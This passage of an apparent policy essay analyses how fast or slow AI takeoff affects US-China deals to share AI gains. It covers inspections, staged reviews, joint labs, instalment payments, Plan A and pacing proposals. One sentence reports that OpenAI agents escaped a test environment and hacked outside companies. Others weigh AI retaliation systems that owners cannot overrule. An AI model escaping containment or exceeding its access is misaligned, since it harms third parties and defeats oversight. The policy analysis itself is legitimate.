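Current evidence slightly favours this case. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but most economists still expect small effects on growth. For poorer countries, a lag of about ten years makes slow returns likely however fast AI improves. The lag between the United States and China should be much shorter, so they could still see the more favourable case, in which AI improves quickly and the gains spread quickly.

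### What to measure

The most useful measure of AI ability would be the rate of progress at several companies in both countries, including progress on models they have not released. Released models are a poor guide to that rate, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that even the abilities of released models are getting harder to measure. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. If the rate of progress kept rising for several quarters after growth in the companies' compute stopped accelerating, that would be strong evidence of a fast takeoff.

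Another sign is how much work AI does with no human help. At Google DeepMind, the share of proposed code changes that staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5 percent in April 2026 to 11.9 percent in September, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it will reach 50 percent in about three and a half years, or in about 16 months if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Another year of data should make it fairly clear which projection is closer.

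Governments could gauge the leader's returns by comparing AI companies' profits, after the cost of chips and data centres, with growth in the rest of the economy. Rising profits alone might only mean AI companies were taking business from other firms. A lasting rise in output per worker across many industries would be better evidence that large returns had arrived.

Returns to partner countries need to be measured separately, because people in poorer countries already use chatbots without much effect on national income. One measure is how quickly the cost of robots and other machines falls relative to local wages, which determines the lag in Coefficient Giving's model. Another is the share of work that firms in poorer countries have automated. The International Monetary Fund has compared estimates of AI use on Windows computers across countries. These estimates are a start, but they cover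 office software much better than farms, mines and workshops.

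## Agreements that could hold under either speed

Governments would have to sign a sharing agreement before they knew how fast takeoff would be, so its terms should work at any speed. Forethought describes five ways to keep such a deal in place without a higher authority, and is more optimistic than not that some combination would work. Takeoff speed would create different problems for each one.

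### Growing in proportion

The simplest agreement is for both countries to grow at the same rate and answer small breaches with small penalties. As long as neither gets far ahead, each can still punish the other, so the repeated game continues. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the SALT and START treaties, which limited nuclear arsenals and relied on satellites and inspectors to check compliance. The two countries also limited missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. AI rivals could likewise leave each other some way to disable their systems, so that a cheater would need a much larger lead before it could safely abandon the agreement.

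Two countries that start out equal would also have to agree on growth rates to stay roughly equal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the AI Futures Project's proposed American-Chinese deal, gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one.

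A fast takeoff makes it much harder to keep a cheater's lead small. Suppose inspectors visit every three months and a cheater secretly improves its AI at twice the agreed pace. If the agreed pace doubles AI capability every year, the cheater's AI is 19 percent more capable than agreed by the next visit, and a modest penalty is a sensible response. If the agreed pace doubles capability every month, the cheater's AI is eight times as capable as agreed. Inspectors would have to visit about once a week to hold the lead to 19 percent.

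### Renegotiating in stages

A first agreement could cover only the next stage and leave later gains to future talks. Forethought thinks the Antarctic Treaty's 30-year review arguably made that treaty possible. In 1991, when the 30 years were up, members agreed to ban mining on the continent. But none of them expected Antarctica to determine which country would dominate the others, so they had little reason to race for an advantage before the review.

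AI powers would have a strong incentive to spend on their bargaining position before the gains from AI are divided. Suppose the next stage is worth 100, and two countries will divide it in proportion to what each has spent on its position. Each does best by spending 25, so together they use up half the gains. If a treaty guarantees each country 40 and leaves only 20 open, each spends 5. A fast takeoff makes this spending race worse, because the next stage may be worth ten times as much and spending rises with the value at stake.

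Review dates are also hard to set without knowing the speed. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes interim terms that last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. If takeoff lasts one year, the review could come four years after one country has won. If takeoff lasts 20 years, the review comes a quarter of the way through.

Tying an agreement's reviews to measured AI ability would place them at the same stage of a fast or slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, reviews might be only days apart, so the existing terms should stay in force unless both sides agree to change them.

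### AI systems that bind their owners

A country could hand the decision to retaliate for a breach to an AI system that it can't overrule. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation, but an AI system could match its response to the size of the breach. A country could also use the self-disabling systems mentioned earlier. Its rival would need to inspect either kind of system.

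Machines can respond within minutes, which suits a fast takeoff, but engineers need time to build them, which a fast takeoff may not allow. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make current AI systems refuse to violate international agreements after a few years of research, but that doing the same with future systems may be extremely difficult.

A slow takeoff leaves more time for an automatic retaliation system to retaliate by accident. If the chance of this is 1 percent each year, it is about 2 percent over two years and 18 percent over twenty. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, explains that mistakes are likely because the evidence would be less clear than missiles on radar. The sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree with each other.

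### A joint enforcer and merged functions

The countries could build an enforcer together instead of trusting each other's machines. Forethought imagines an impartial military force run by AI systems and strong enough to deter either country. A world police force has never been feasible, partly because every country would try to capture it. But Forethought argues that AI systems designed by both sides could, in principle, be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

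The force would also have to keep up with the countries it polices. A force that gets its upgrades six months late is weaker by a factor of about 1.4 if military technology becomes twice as good every year, and by a factor of 64 if the technology becomes twice as good every month.

Countries can also merge functions until leaving would hurt them both. Members of the European Union did this with trade, competition policy and, in many cases, currency, partly to make conflict less thinkable. Suppose countries A and B in the earlier game merge functions, so that neither can easily work alone. If this lowers what each gets without an agreement from 2 to 1, and the cheater's payoff from 7 to 6, the cooperation threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

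Europe's mergers took decades, and a fast takeoff might leave only months. Setting up a joint AI laboratory is a smaller job. Once it exists, it would probably hold up better in a fast takeoff than the other arrangements, because neither partner would have a separate project to pull ahead with. However, *5 Plan A scenarios* points out that a single site is hard to govern, though easy to monitor. The partners would have to settle disputes, stop people from smuggling out new algorithms, and agree on where to put the laboratory, since the host would have physical control of it.

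### Paying early and in instalments

Early payments can help an agreement through the weak first years of a slow takeoff if one partner is more patient than the other.

Suppose takeoff takes 30 years and raises each country's annual surplus from 1 to 10, and either country could gain 20 by cheating. The follower has a discount factor of 0.9 and would lose only 12.8 by cheating at the start, so it cheats. The leader has a discount factor of 0.95 and would lose about 58, well above the 20 it would gain.

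The leader now pays the follower an extra 1.2 at the end of each of the first 11 years, and stops paying if the follower cheats.

| Years since signing | Follower's loss from cheating, without instalments | Follower's loss from cheating, with instalments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 21.0 |
| 11 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

The follower's loss from cheating now stays above 20 throughout, so the agreement holds. Its cooperation threshold at signing falls from 0.92 to 0.90, a modest change but enough for this government. By the time the payments end, the large gains are near enough to sustain the agreement without further payments. The instalments cost the leader about 10 in present value, and it would still lose 48 by cheating.

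A single payment at the start wouldn't work, because the follower could take the money and cheat the next day. Instalments wouldn't help either if both governments had a discount factor of 0.9, because the leader would then want to cheat too.

The same clause would cost the leader little if takeoff is fast, because the leader would make only a few payments if the treaty ends them once the large gains arrive. In a five-year takeoff, the follower would lose 62 by cheating even without instalments. But payments would not prevent a sudden shift in power, so a treaty would also need terms that keep the follower strong.

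*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests matching each instalment with a small, reversible step by the other side. For example, China could halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States broke its word. The essay also warns that countries might speed up their programmes first to have more to give up in a deal.

### Three proposals compared

MacAskill's project would combine several of these devices in one organisation modelled on Intelsat, through which countries jointly ran communications satellites. The United States, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and some countries essential to making chips would found it and hire companies to build AGI and then superintelligence. *Sharing the AI Windfall* instead sets out several bargains that Washington could choose from. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a third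 proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and inspect each other's data centres.

| Proposal | What is shared | When | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Ownership: 52% for the United States, 15% for other founders, 23% for sale, 10% free to countries in good standing. Also cheap model access | From the founding, on interim terms | Founders can switch off the data centres. Outsiders that train frontier models lose their shares, model access and AI trade |
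| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Money, monitored or older models, security guarantees, some say in decisions | In phases, with reversible steps first | Agreed sanctions, or loss of assets held by a third party |
| Plan A | Published research, access to the models, cash for adults abroad | Research early in the deal, cash in the 2030s | Rivals destroy the data centres built since the deal |

MacAskill's division may offer China too little to win it over. Half of the free 10 percent is split equally among countries and half by population, so China would get about 0.9 percent of the total if every country qualified. It could buy more, but the United States would still hold a majority of the votes and decide most questions alone. China would settle for the free share alone only if it put its chance of winning the race below about 49 percent on the insurance argument's logarithmic scale, or below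 about 8 percent on the square-root scale.

The other founders get more protection than China does. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and decrypting the model would require two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches.

Plan A would share technology with China and money with other countries. China would receive no payments because the plan assumes it will have its own boom. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the United States would pay about 4 billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 a year each, rising to $10,000 by 2035. By then each American adult would receive $1 million a year. A foreign recipient would get 1 percent as much, but because there are only about 270 million American adults, roughly 13 percent of the money would go abroad. The $10,000 would also be more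 than twice today's average income in poorer countries. These sums depend on the plan's forecast of extraordinarily fast growth.

The three proposals differ most in how they would punish a breach. *Sharing the AI Windfall* admits that sanctions and deposits may stop working once a country nears a decisive strategic advantage. Plan A tries to prevent that by putting new American data centres in a country such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in a country such as Canada, so that each rival could destroy the other's without starting a world war.

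It is doubtful that either country would carry out the threat to destroy the data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own as well. Each country would still have some older chips in storage, but the United States has far more of them. China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, which would damage its chances in the race that followed. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but this brings back the risk of accidents.

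Plan A also lacks a procedure for ordinary disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue until they reach a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries won't put their economies at each other's mercy without agreed steps short of mutual destruction. One of the plan's authors replied that case-by-case bargaining with open research would still be better than the present situation, and invited better suggestions. Small, escalating penalties, as in proportional growth, would provide part of the missing procedure.

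In an interview for Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that he and his coauthors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### Speed as a term of the agreement

Countries could also agree on the speed itself. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. A week before the statement, Axios reports, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside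 companies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. One measure in the essay is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

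A fixed wait for each new generation of models lengthens a fast takeoff proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose takeoff involves six generations and each wait lasts two to three months, adding 12 to 18 months in total. A six-month takeoff would then last three or four times as long, while a ten-year one would hardly change. If the rule bound only American companies, Chinese ones could use the time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects this effect to be limited, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress.

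A rule that slows AI development gives countries more time to set up inspections and negotiate. But a cheater ignores the rule, and its development speeds up as computing power grows, as in Gan's test of a pause.

Plan A is an extreme case because it holds back software while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff driven by AI research about five times as fast. If the plan broke down, takeoff would therefore be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. The last column below applies these speedups to the earlier game between countries A and B, in which sharing lasts only if a secret project has at most about a 21 percent chance of success.

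| Deal breaks down in | A takeoff that would have lasted a year lasts | Inspectors must find a secret project, on average, within |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | 8 months |
| 2033 | 2 weeks | 9 days |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 9 hours |

Forethought therefore leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. The response window would then shrink less, and governments could add chips later if needed, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and developers may find it safer to scale up AI whose reasoning they can read than to invent new designs. Fewer chips might also mean smaller gains to share in the early years.

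Delay weakens an agreement if it postpones those gains. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tenfold rise in the surplus, moving the large gains from year 2 to year 10 lowers the largest temptation the agreement can withstand from 82 times today's annual surplus to 40 times. If the countries hold back only the most advanced models and the large gains still arrive in year 4, the limit is 68 times. Plan A aims for something like this, with AI at the level of top human experts transforming the economy years before superintelligence. A speed limit therefore harms sharing least when it applies to new capabilities and leaves companies free to spread existing ones.

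The treaty also has to outlast the delay. Astral Codex Ten notes that the last American-Russian nuclear arms treaty, New START, expired in 2026 after being suspended in 2023, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A assumes that each country could hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to become decisive.

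### What governments have offered

Governments have offered far less than any of these proposals. In September 2026 ministers from the G20 (2026), a group of major economies, adopted AI objectives that refer to benefits being "widely shared". Members committed only to seek more training, apprenticeships and voluntary exchange of information. They affirmed the value of investing in computing and connectivity but pledged no money, models or chips. China and Russia joined the other members that month in backing an American-led accord on light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Rivals can evidently agree on a common text on AI when it requires little of them.

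The G20's declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 gave more attention to poorer countries. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes the declaration's call for digital public infrastructure and help for countries with little technical capacity. But the United States, the country with the most to share, didn't attend the summit or join the declaration. At the same meeting, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI. Its principles, as reported in The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*, cover human oversight, safety, transparency and bans on harmful uses, but not how to divide the gains.

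Britain's proposed Manchester Compact also leaves out any commitment to share gains. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* gives the last as "maximising benefits", without specifying who would receive them. Burnham's one concrete offer to other countries is the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. That would help them inspect AI models and so detect cheating, but it is a very shallow form of sharing.

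American support is uncertain. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed international guardrails and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Burnham hopes to sign the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which would leave 13 months to turn principles into a working agreement. Burnham accepts that countries can't wait for the summit, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami. A leading country could tie a small first share of the gains to those standards, such as computing time for countries that accept inspections, without first settling how to divide the rest.
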